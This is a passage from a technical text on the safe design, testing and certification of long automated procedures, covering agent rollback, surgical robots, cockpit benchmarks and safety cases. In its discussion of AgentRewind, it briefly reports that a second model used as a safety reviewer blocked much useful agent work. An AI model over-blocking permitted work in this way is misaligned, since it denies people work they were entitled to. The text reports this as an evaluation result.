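More time doesn't help the person taking over if they get the wrong information or have no clear task. About three minutes after the crash, the Cruise taxi sent the remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise initially classified the accident as minor. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no indication that the remote staff did, although they knew the taxi had hit a pedestrian. A handover message should include what the system has done since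 the fault began and what information it lacks, and the operator's instructions should specify whom to call.

Some systems have nobody to hand over to. Garmin's Autoland is for flights on which the pilot can no longer fly, so its fallback has to work without a pilot. It has landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

### Undoing what software has done

A software agent can often reverse its actions, so it has more options than a reactor does. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Rollback restores that copy, as when a program replaces a damaged spreadsheet with the version from ten minutes ago. Rollback works only on what the system has saved and still controls.

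Everything else needs compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. A refund compensates for a payment, and a second email can correct a false one. Compensation leaves traces, since the customer has still read the false email and the bank may keep its fee. It can also fail. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds no hire car is available, it should cancel the hotel and then the flight, but the airline may refuse. Designers can reduce this risk by putting the steps most likely to fail first and those hardest to undo last. The agent would then check for a car before buying the flight.

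Mixing the two methods can cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays invoice 4417, for $8,000, and then damages a spreadsheet. The software restores the agent and its files to a checkpoint from before the payment. This repairs the spreadsheet but doesn't reverse the payment, and the agent's restored history has no record of it. When the agent reaches the payment step again, it pays the $8,000 a second time.

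Unique request identifiers can prevent this. The agent's software attaches an identifier to each payment request, and the bank's system stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the system returns the first result and moves no money. Programmers use this method for lost connections, when a program receives no answer and resends the identical request. A restored agent, however, writes a new request, and its wording or amount may differ from the first.

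| What the agent sends after the rollback | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, with the stored identifier | Same | No second payment |
| The same request, with a new random identifier | Different | Second payment |
| "October invoice 4417" instead of "Invoice 4417", with an identifier calculated from the text | Different | Second payment |
| A corrected amount of $8,200, with an identifier based on the invoice number | Same | The bank's system should reject the mismatch |

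The payment tool should therefore create the identifier itself, from facts that stay the same however the agent phrases the request, such as the supplier and the invoice number. If a customer pays an invoice in instalments, the identifier needs the instalment number too, or the tool will block a legitimate payment. The tool should keep its record of payments somewhere that the rollback doesn't touch, and search it before each new payment. This also helps prevent duplicate payments when a bank deletes old identifiers after a day or two.

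### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback system for language-model agents. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files before each decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it can't make progress, it asks for a list of checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files together and adds the note to the context.

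The software reads the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it does not repeat a payment made before the checkpoint. A payment made after the checkpoint is still a problem because the rollback does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, and if the agent leaves the payment out of its note, the restored context contains no record of it.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. One task shows how easily an agent can pass a commit point in software. The agent had to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. Removing the passwords involves purging old data that no branch uses, including the colleagues' work, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently destroys that work.

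The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action for safety | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

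AgentRewind's advantage over starting again with GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, but its other differences from the alternatives are statistically significant. Most of the gain came on longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, the gain over continuing was smaller, at four tasks (83.1% against 78.7%). The safety reviewer's low score shows that a small model blocked a lot of useful work, but it is weak evidence about safety because the tests did not measure how much harm the reviewer prevented.

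In another test, 50 failed runs were each resumed from the point of failure, once with AgentRewind and once without it. Fifteen runs succeeded with AgentRewind and 4 succeeded without it. The agent received the same account of the failure and the same request to try something different in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of being able to go back.

The most useful result for designers comes from tests with GPT-5.4 that switched off parts of the system. When the software restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for an agent that never went back. The agent's history then no longer matched its files. An agent that returns to a point before a payment has the same mismatch with its bank account. Without the note, success was 51.2%, presumably because the agent often repeated its mistake. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that restoring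 an agent's own state would have been enough in only about a third of failed runs.

These results depend on feedback from the test environment. Each time an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement it had not met. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to reveal that a run has stalled, and an agent that moves customer records may get no such feedback. Even within the workspace, the rollback does not restore some files, including those that hold passwords and settings. An agent that points a settings file at the live database could return to an earlier checkpoint and still be connected to that database.

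### When restarting should require a person

A system that has stopped itself could also restart itself, and a designer has to decide when it may. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, give different answers for different kinds of stop. Their humanoid robot fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon in a simulated operating theatre. It has three layers of protection, each with more authority than the one before:

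- Near the surgeon's working area, the robot slows down, and it stops at the boundary. It can speed up again as soon as it has moved away.
- While it hands over an object, a vision-language model watches for unexpected closeness or movement. If it detects a risk, the robot backs away, and it resumes when the model classifies the situation as safe.
- A separate supervisor measures force, joint speed and shaking. If any of them is abnormal, the robot stops and stays stopped until it receives a recovery signal from outside.

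Engineers call the last kind of stop latched. Let $e_t$ be true when the supervisor detects an abnormal reading at time $t$, and $r_t$ when the recovery signal is present. The robot is stopped, written $\ell_t$, according to the rule

$$\ell_t = e_t \lor (\ell_{t-1} \land \neg r_t),$$

where $\land$ means "and". Once the robot has stopped, a normal reading is not enough to release it. The recovery signal is not enough either if the reading is still abnormal.

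The difference between the layers is sensible. The robot can measure its distance from the surgeon, so it can detect when it no longer needs to slow down. A sudden force is harder to interpret. The robot may have bumped a table or trapped someone's hand, and the force may drop because the hand is free or because the instrument has fallen into the patient, so a person has to look. A latched stop would also have suited the Cruise taxi, whose software detected a collision but misidentified where it had happened.

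Jia and colleagues require an explicit external signal, but their rule does not specify who sends it. If another program sent the signal automatically after ten seconds, the latch would be little more than a delay. The signal should come from a person who has checked the robot, the patient and the space around them. While waiting for the signal, a humanoid robot still has to keep its balance.

The layers also work at different speeds. On average, the robot responded to a force in about 20 milliseconds and to a visual hazard in about 4.8 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres a second would travel 5 millimetres before the force response and 1.2 metres before the visual one. The vision-language model is therefore too slow to prevent a sudden collision, and the force supervisor reacts only once contact has begun.

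When the cameras could not see the hazard, the robot responded in all five trials with the supervisor switched on and in 40% of trials with it off. With so few trials, the true response rate with the supervisor on could be as low as 57%. The trials did not measure how safely the robot restarts.

After the stop is released, the old plan may no longer fit. RoboAssist checks facts such as the robot's position and what it is holding, keeps the remaining tasks that are still valid and replans the rest. When the surgeon changed the order of deliveries partway through, this method completed 13 of 16 trials, compared with 11 for a version that replanned all the unfinished tasks. That difference is too small to show that it is more reliable, but it replanned in 1.2 seconds on average instead of 3.6, so the surgeon waits less.

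## Testing the whole procedure and reading the results

Monitors, fallbacks and recovery steps can each pass their own tests and still fail when run in sequence, as Starliner's separately tested flight phases did. A test plan for a long procedure therefore needs complete runs to find these problems and smaller tests to find their causes. Engineers also need to interpret the results carefully, because a few successful runs are weaker evidence than they seem.

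### A test plan

The table applies six kinds of test to the resin plant.

| Kind of test | Example | Problem it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Purge the vessel with a weak nitrogen supply | The controller counts cycles and never measures oxygen |
| Transition | Hold for three hours after the purge, then start loading | The controller relies on an old oxygen reading |
| Complete run | Make a batch, empty the vessel and start another | Resin left in the outlet slows the next batch |
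| Injected fault | Stop the main cooling pump during each step in turn | The controller shuts everything down when it should keep cooling |
| Changed conditions | Use cooling water at its warmest summer temperature | The backup pump can no longer remove enough heat |
| Repeated runs | Make the same batch 20 times | The catalyst valve occasionally sticks |

Single-step tests take little effort to run, and engineers can easily trace the failures these tests reveal. Transition tests should include the fallbacks, because a normal run never resumes from a hold.

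The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Seven steps, ten faults, four sets of conditions and five repeats make 1,400 runs, and if a batch takes eight hours, one vessel would need well over a year. Engineers can use the hazard list to choose which faults to test, and the steps around a commit point deserve the most runs.

Some combinations are still worth testing, because a system may cope with two difficulties separately but not together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests language-model agents this way on 20 tasks, such as scheduling and travel booking, with three levels of change to the instructions, each with and without tool faults. Each agent attempts every combination twice, for a total of 240 runs, but two repeats show little about how much an agent varies on any one task.

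### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. Tsai and Hariri specified each fault in their driving tests by its type, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should cause. In the resin plant, a tester might stop the main pump completely for ten minutes once the reaction reaches 80 °C, with overheating as the expected hazard.

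A fault that is harmless at one stage of a procedure can be dangerous at another. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) reports that a delayed sensor signal in a simulated car did no serious harm in the first 120 seconds but caused unacceptable changes in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds, so a two-minute test would have missed the problem.

Testers also need fault-free runs for comparison. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks for language-model agents. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem at a comparable point in 26.8% of fault-free runs, so the injected fault may not explain all of the 58.8%.

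Recovery is even harder to judge without a baseline. When the same model did the same task twice with no fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who compared one faulty run with one normal run could easily blame the fault for ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) allows for such variation by using 8 to 13 fault-free runs of each task and 15 to 25 runs with a corrupted model weight.

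The tester must also confirm that the fault occurred. In 29% of Kraishan's missing-tool runs, the agent never called the missing tool. Kraishan excluded these runs because counting them as recoveries would have overstated the agents' ability to recover. The study tested six older models, so its percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents, but its method would work for any agent.

### What simulation can replace

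Simulation lets engineers run thousands of variations and inject faults that would be too dangerous in a real plant or aircraft. It cannot reveal a problem that depends on something missing from the model, so testers gradually replace simulated parts with real ones.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of tests. Engineers start with a simple simulation, then use a more detailed one checked against spacecraft data. Next they run the software on the real flight processor, which can reveal timing problems, and then connect real sensors and actuators. Laboratory robots can also imitate the spacecraft's motion. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a robot's positioning error of one centimetre represents 10 metres, which tests how well the software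 handles noise. The last stage is a test in orbit.

Hobbs and colleagues want every stage to be closed-loop, meaning the system's actions change what it senses next. Spacecraft tests often use recorded data instead. These tests can show whether the software accepts an input and produces an output, but the recorded data stay the same whatever the software decides.

Choosing the version of a model with the lowest error on recorded data can mean choosing the most dangerous one. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix by imitating surgeons. They compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 attempts each. As they retrained more of the vision model, the average prediction error on recorded surgery fell from 0.152 to 0.142. Across the same versions, the share of simulated attempts in which an instrument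 strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

The simulator was useful for rejecting bad designs, but its percentages were poor estimates of how the real robot would perform. The chosen design strayed too far from the entry point in 19% of simulated attempts, but never did so when it controlled a real robot on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes. The simulator used typical values for tissue stiffness instead of measurements from the specimen, which may explain part of the difference.

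Engineers should check a simulator by using it to predict real runs that they did not use to build it. They should compare the predicted and actual course of each run, as well as the final outcome. Suppose a simulated reaction peaks at 92 °C after 40 minutes, and the real one reaches the same peak after 25. The simulator would pass a check on peak temperature alone, but operators would have 15 minutes less than predicted to respond to a fault. The comparison should include conditions near the system's limits, because a simulator that is accurate in mild conditions can be wrong in severe ones.

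Tests with real hardware take much longer. *FaultGene* (2026) estimates the time needed to run 1,000 driving tests, covering 20 types of fault, on real vehicle hardware in a simulated world. Using a language model to prepare the faults would cut preparation from 240 hours to about three. The total would fall only from 440 hours to 203, because each test still takes 12 minutes on the equipment.

### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

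*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can carry out complete emergency procedures in light aircraft. The model plays the pilot who monitors the aircraft and operates its systems, while an imaginary captain flies. The model reads instruments and sets switches through software tools. It cannot directly change hidden facts, such as whether the engine is on fire, which the simulated cockpit updates only when the model has taken the necessary actions.

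The 73 tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency from the handbooks of two aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They include 259 safety constraints, such as keeping the cabin vents closed until an electrical fire is out. If a model breaks a constraint, the cockpit carries out the action without a warning, and the violation counts even if the model later corrects it. Yuan and colleagues checked each task with two simple programs. One did nothing and had to score zero, while the other followed a reference solution and had to reach every goal without a violation.

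Each of twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal and broke no safety constraint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, 72.6%, followed by gemini-3.5-flash with 59.4% and qwen3.7-max with 58.9%. The lowest rate was 12.3%.

GPT-5.6-sol broke a constraint in six of its 219 runs. In another 54, it broke none but did not finish the procedure. Those 54 runs were not necessarily safe, because a model can leave a fire burning without breaking any constraint. Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved every critical goal but missed some other requirement.

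GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three repeats on 53.4% of the tasks. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, the expected share would be

$$0.726^3 \approx 0.38.$$

The observed share is much higher because the successes were concentrated in some tasks, as results for six of the emergencies show.

| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6-sol's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in flight, Piper | 12 | 97% |
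| Alternator failure, Piper | 5 | 93% |
| Engine failure during take-off, Piper | 11 | 91% |
| Engine restart in flight, Cessna | 10 | 73% |
| Electrical fire, Cessna | 10 | 47% |
| Engine fire, Piper | 4 | 8% |

Giving each of the 12 emergencies its own success rate raises the expected share from 38% to about 52%, close to the observed 53.4%. This check is rough because the rates come from the same runs, but it suggests that most of the difference comes from the type of emergency. An operator could therefore avoid using the model for engine fires, whereas failures spread evenly over all tasks would be much harder to avoid.

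The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. When each kind of emergency, rather than each task, is given equal weight, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate falls to 65.6%. Neither figure predicts its success rate in service, because real emergencies do not occur in the benchmark's proportions.

The models received no handbook text or checklist, so they had to rely on general knowledge of aviation. In an engine fire on the Piper, three of the four models that Yuan and colleagues studied closely closed the cowl flap, an air outlet on the engine cover, to starve the fire of oxygen, although the handbook requires the flap to be open. In an electrical fire on the Cessna, one model mistakenly left the standby battery on. After receiving the fire warning five more times, it inferred that the light might stay on until a reset and restored the main power while the fire was still burning.

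Models also omitted steps that they had completed in other runs of the same task. This was true of 88% of the omissions in GPT-5.6-sol's failed runs. A checklist would probably prevent many of these omissions, so the same models might score higher with one. The test also did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models. The results are therefore best read as evidence about unaided models from earlier in 2026.

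### Two surgical robots

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot trained by imitation completed part of a gallbladder operation on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The organs were outside the animals' bodies, and the robot had not encountered them before. The ZME Science title *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans* overstates this result.

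The robot performed the phase in which a surgeon closes and cuts the two tubes connected to the gallbladder. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube, cuts it and does the same with the other tube. After each clip or cut, the arm returns to its starting position. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot paused there for people to load new clips and change instruments. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

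People had also prepared the tissue used to train the robot. Hansen and colleagues report that they separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue and excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy. If the team selected the eight test organs in the same way, the result applies only to ordinary anatomy.

The robot recovered from some of its own mistakes. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show it aiming a clip at both tubes at once, then correcting itself. Another shows it working with red dye, which it had not encountered in training, in place of blood. These are useful tests of changed conditions, but they don't reproduce the breathing and bleeding of a living patient.

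The robot that Yee and colleagues trained operated on four live rabbits. In each, it was supposed to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up the second instrument and cut the tissue with an electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in and could take back control at any time. Software was originally supposed to recognize the phase from video, but with the endoscope used in these operations, its classification matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

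The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, working under its own control for between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, a check on the arm's joint limits stopped the robot at the handover, before the learned controller could act, and people completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the team found no obvious abnormality.

There are several ways to count these results. The whole system completed three of four operations, the learned controller completed all three that it started, and all four rabbits survived. Researchers should choose their measure before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the most flattering one.

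### What the counts show

Eight successes in eight attempts do not prove that the robot always succeeds. If its true chance of success is $p$ and the attempts are independent, it will succeed in all $n$ attempts with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For eight out of eight, $p_L$ is about 69%. A robot with a lower success rate than that would complete eight attempts in a row less than one time in twenty. When one attempt out of four fails, the bound is the solution of

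$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.05,$$

which is about 25%.

| Result | Successes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H completes its phase of the operation | 8 of 8 | 69% |
| The rabbit system completes the operation | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| The learned controller finishes once it has started | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| The rabbit survives the week | 4 of 4 | 47% |

The tests are too small to rule out low true rates, but these bounds do not show that the rates are low. Pooling the two studies would not help, because they used different robots, operations and tissue. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of research up to March 2026, also found the studies it covered too different to combine statistically.

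Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't raise the lower bound for a whole operation either. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 tasks without a final failure. If the tasks were independent and equally reliable, the lower bound on each task's success rate would be about 97.8%. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, so its lower bound would be $0.978^{17}$, which is again about 69%. In practice the tasks are not independent, because an organ with awkward anatomy can make all 17 harder.

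Safety claims usually concern much rarer failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $q$, a tester who observes no failures needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

runs. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, that is 2,995 runs. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,740. At 12 minutes each, 2,995 runs would take 599 hours on one test rig. For an eight-hour batch of resin, they would take one vessel about 2.7 years.

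The runs must also be representative, so testers should sample them from the operating envelope in the proportions the system will meet in service. Repeating a fully predictable simulation 2,995 times with the same inputs provides no more evidence than running it once. Even with varied inputs, the calculation bounds only failures in the simulator. Applying that bound to the real system requires separate evidence that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

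### Certifying one failure in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistics to certify AI systems. An authority first sets the maximum acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then tests the system on inputs sampled from that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound does not exceed that maximum. The authority must state openly how much risk it accepts, and an outside assessor can repeat the test without access to the system's internal workings.

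Their example is a vision system for automatic braking, with a limit of one failure in a billion and 99% confidence. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, lets the developer calculate the number of samples needed in advance. They do not calculate that number, and the example contains no measured results.

If the measured failure rate is zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires

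$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2q^2}$$

samples to show with 99% confidence that the true rate is at most $q$. A zero-failure binomial test, which is the calculation used above for complete runs, needs far fewer.

| Claim | Zero-failure binomial test | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |
| Below one in a billion, with 99% confidence | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 billion billion |

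At 1,000 images a second, testing for a failure rate of one in a billion would take 53 days with the binomial test and about 73 million years with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires so many samples because it allows for results that vary widely, whereas a system that almost never fails gives nearly the same result every time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative, but it is too conservative to use at this failure rate.

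Around each sampled image, their method fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence in wrong answers and uses the fit to estimate how often a small change to the image would cause a mistake. This can reduce the number of changes the developer has to test compared with simply counting failures, but the estimate for very rare mistakes depends on the shape of the distribution far from most of the data. In one check on a language model with typing errors, the method estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is a good result for most purposes, but the 0.17-percentage-point difference is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

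Levy and Perl take their limit from aviation, where it applies to each hour of operation, but their test samples individual images. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour. If one image in a billion led to an independent failure, the hourly rate would be about one in 9,000. A braking system can often work despite one misread image, so the real rate may be much lower, but the developer needs a model of the whole system to calculate it. A long procedure needs such a model even more, because the test covers a single image classifier and not the steps that depend on it.

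### When conditions change

Both the binomial test and Hoeffding's inequality apply only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a delivery drone fails on one windy flight in 50 and one calm flight in 10,000. If 2% of flights are windy, it fails about once in 2,000 flights. If the operator moves it to a coast where 20% are windy, it fails about once in 245. A bound of one in 1,000 from the original site would then be wrong, even though the drone has not changed. Levy and Perl accept this limit and say that a material change in conditions immediately invalidates the certified rate.

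Changes to the system have a similar effect. If engineers correct a fault after 2,000 runs, those runs tested a different version. They may still be useful evidence if the correction affects only one isolated step, but the engineers would have to justify including them in the count for the new version.

Testers can prepare for some changes by calculating separate bounds for different conditions. For example, 100 windy flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that kind of wind is below 3%. The operator could then estimate the risk at a windier site by increasing the proportion of windy flights in the calculation. This works only for conditions the testers included. If they never flew in icing conditions, 2,995 successful flights provide no bound on the drone's failure rate in those conditions.

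## Building the safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It explains how test results combine with other facts to support a claim about safety in service, which test results can't support alone. For example, a drone's 2,995 flights without a failure support such a claim only if somebody would have noticed a failure.

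Many approvals rely on standards that prescribe how developers must work and what evidence they must produce. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) contrasts these standards with safety cases. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, requires a demanding form of test coverage, but Rushby finds it unclear whether this evidence is meant to show adequate testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions. Prescribed evidence can work well in a field that changes slowly, because long experience supports the prescriptions. Developers of a new kind of system have no such experience, so they have to give their reasons for thinking it is safe.

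### Claims, reasons, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to diagram the result. The table shows its main symbols, with an example from the resin plant.

| Part of the argument | GSN name and symbol | Example |
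|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | The controller never loads flammable material while the vessel contains 1% oxygen or more |
| Reason | Strategy, a parallelogram | Consider every way in which loading can begin |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Results of 200 tests in which the controller had to refuse to load |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The gas sample represents the whole vessel |
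| Context | Rounded rectangle | The plant's operating envelope |

An assessor who thinks air could remain in a side pipe can point to the assumption that none does and ask for evidence. In a 300-page report, the same assumption might appear only in a description of the pipework.

The diagram does not make the reasoning sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a step deductive if the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and note that in many safety cases they only make it likely. A step that covers "every way in which loading can begin" is deductive only if the list of ways is complete. The developers might list a normal start and a restart after a hold, but forget that a maintenance engineer can open the feed valve by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want completeness to be a separate claim with its own evidence. Early in a project, before that evidence exists,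 the developers can add a claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported.

### An argument for a whole run

No one can examine every possible run of a long procedure, but mathematical induction can cover them all by examining one step at a time. Let $J$ be the invariants that keep people and equipment safe, and let $Q_k$ be the precondition of step $k$. For a procedure of $n$ steps, let $Q_{n+1}$ be the goal, which must itself be a safe state. The argument needs two claims:

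1. When the run starts, $J$ and $Q_1$ are true.
2. If $J$ and $Q_k$ are true when step $k$ begins, $J$ stays true throughout the step. Within a time limit, either $Q_{k+1}$ becomes true or the system reaches a safe state, with $J$ still true on the way there.

The first claim implies that step 1 is safe to begin. The second implies that step 1 ends either in a safe state or with everything step 2 needs. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so $J$ is true for the whole run and the run ends in a safe state.

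In the resin plant, the purge ends either with an oxygen reading below 1%, which is the precondition for loading, or with the vessel closed and an operator on the way. Both outcomes are easy to justify. The second claim is much harder to support once the catalyst is in the vessel, because the plant can then reach a safe state only by cooling the mixture until the reaction ends or by stopping the reaction with the inhibitor. The engineers have to show that one of these methods works from every condition the reaction could be in when something fails.

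The logic is equally valid for 7 steps and for 700, but the doubts add up. If $d_k$ is the chance that the engineers are wrong about step $k$, then

$$P(\text{at least one step claim is false}) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n.$$

With a 1% doubt about each of seven steps, the chance that the argument contains a false claim is at most 7%. With 100 such steps the limit is 100%, so the calculation gives no assurance. If 60 of the steps open or close a valve, engineers can reduce the doubt by justifying one general account of valve steps and checking that each of the 60 meets its conditions. Most of the doubt then concerns a single account, which they can examine thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing such accounts separately from the safety case, so that specialists can review them and other projects can use them.

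### How the argument breaks

The induction covers only the states that its writers considered. Suppose the catalyst pump should deliver 10 kg, and the writers consider only two states, in which either all of the catalyst is in the vessel or none of it is. A power cut stops the pump after 5 kg, leaving a partial dose that they did not consider. When the power returns, the controller finds no record of a completed step and delivers another 10 kg. The vessel now holds 15 kg, and the reaction may produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

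Steps can also interfere with each other. Suppose the plant has 100 litres of cooling water a minute, a reaction needs 80 and rinsing an empty vessel takes 40. Each step is safe by itself, but if the controller rinses one vessel while another is reacting, the reaction gets only 60. The second claim therefore has to cover whatever else may be happening during a step, including what other agents and people are doing when the system is a software agent. For this reason, Mirto and colleagues want evidence about agents to cover complete runs and the interactions between components.

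A false assumption caused one of the most serious software incidents in flight, according to Rushby. On 1 August 2005, a unit that supplied a Boeing 777's autopilot with motion and air data restarted near Perth, Australia. Its restart program assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements. An argument that the program handled one faulty accelerometer correctly could have been valid and still not have applied to that flight.

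A fault in a shared sensor is especially damaging because it can defeat both outcomes in the second claim. If the resin plant's only temperature probe reads 20 °C too low, the controller overheats the mixture, and a monitor that should inject the inhibitor at 110 °C does not do so until the mixture reaches 130 °C. A backup can also fail if it relies on the main system to report its own faults. On an Airbus A340 in February 2005, two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that appeared healthier was in control, but a fault prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup systems did not start because the computers indicated that at least one of them was still working.

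### What the main methods ask for

SACE, a method from the University of York, covers a complete autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, from defining the operating envelope to verifying the finished system. Each stage ends with a GSN template that the developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The current version, 1.1 (July 2026), mainly revises the verification stage.

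SACE splits the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating envelope and that it remains safe outside it. Developers have to consider how the system approaches the envelope's boundary, crosses it and returns. At each point, they ask whether the system could detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect one that isn't there, or rely on an outdated assessment for too long. For example, a ship that navigates itself only in wide channels could keep control as the channel narrows, or hand control back when the crew is not ready.

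SACE accepts that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. For a driverless car, listing more scenarios therefore cannot close the gap in the induction, and the developers have to give evidence that the gap is small. SACE leaves some matters to other guidance, including groups of cooperating systems and what counts as "sufficiently safe".

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), also from York, applies the same approach to a single machine-learning component, covering its requirements, training data, training, testing and deployment. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the developers might have to justify a maximum position error of two metres, show that the training data include rain and darkness, and test the network on separate images. Britain's Military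 Aviation Authority (2025) lists AMLAS as guidance that applicants can use. Developers cannot use an argument about the network to show that the landing procedure responds properly when the network reports that it can't find a runway.

The American standard UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The latest edition listed is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) explains that this edition added autonomous lorries and material on what happens after a crash, including crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions. UL 4600 gives developers long lists of topics to consider but does not prescribe the form of the safety argument.

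The UL 4600 standard lets developers set their own safety target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard calls a vehicle safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". A developer could meet that definition by accepting a high risk, so an assessor has to examine the choice of target as well as the argument that the vehicle meets it.

Assurance 2.0 focuses on the quality of the reasoning. Developers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Suppose the claim is that the resin plant's oxygen analyser is accurate. One defeater would be that the test used a different analyser, so its result doesn't support the claim. Another would be a log showing the analyser reading zero in ordinary air, which is evidence against the claim. For each defeater, the developers must show that it is mistaken, change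 the system or the argument, or record it as a residual doubt that they have examined and accepted.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence would look different if the claim were false. Let $a$ be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the evidence's weight is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose 99% of accurate analysers pass a test in ordinary air, but so do 90% of analysers that go wrong only at low oxygen levels. The measure is then about 0.05, so a pass is almost no evidence of accuracy. If the test instead uses a reference gas with 1% oxygen, and only 5% of the faulty analysers pass, the measure is 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact numbers, because people would have to guess most of the probabilities.

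| Method | Main task for the developer | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE | Analyse the whole system inside and outside its envelope | A safety case built from GSN templates | Safety work after deployment |
| AMLAS | Justify a component's requirements, data, training and tests | A safety argument for that component | The rest of the system |
| UL 4600 | Address long lists of topics and obtain an independent assessment | A safety case in any suitable form | How much risk is acceptable |
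| Assurance 2.0 | Tighten each reasoning step and look for reasons to doubt it | An argument with its doubts on record | How much evidence is enough |

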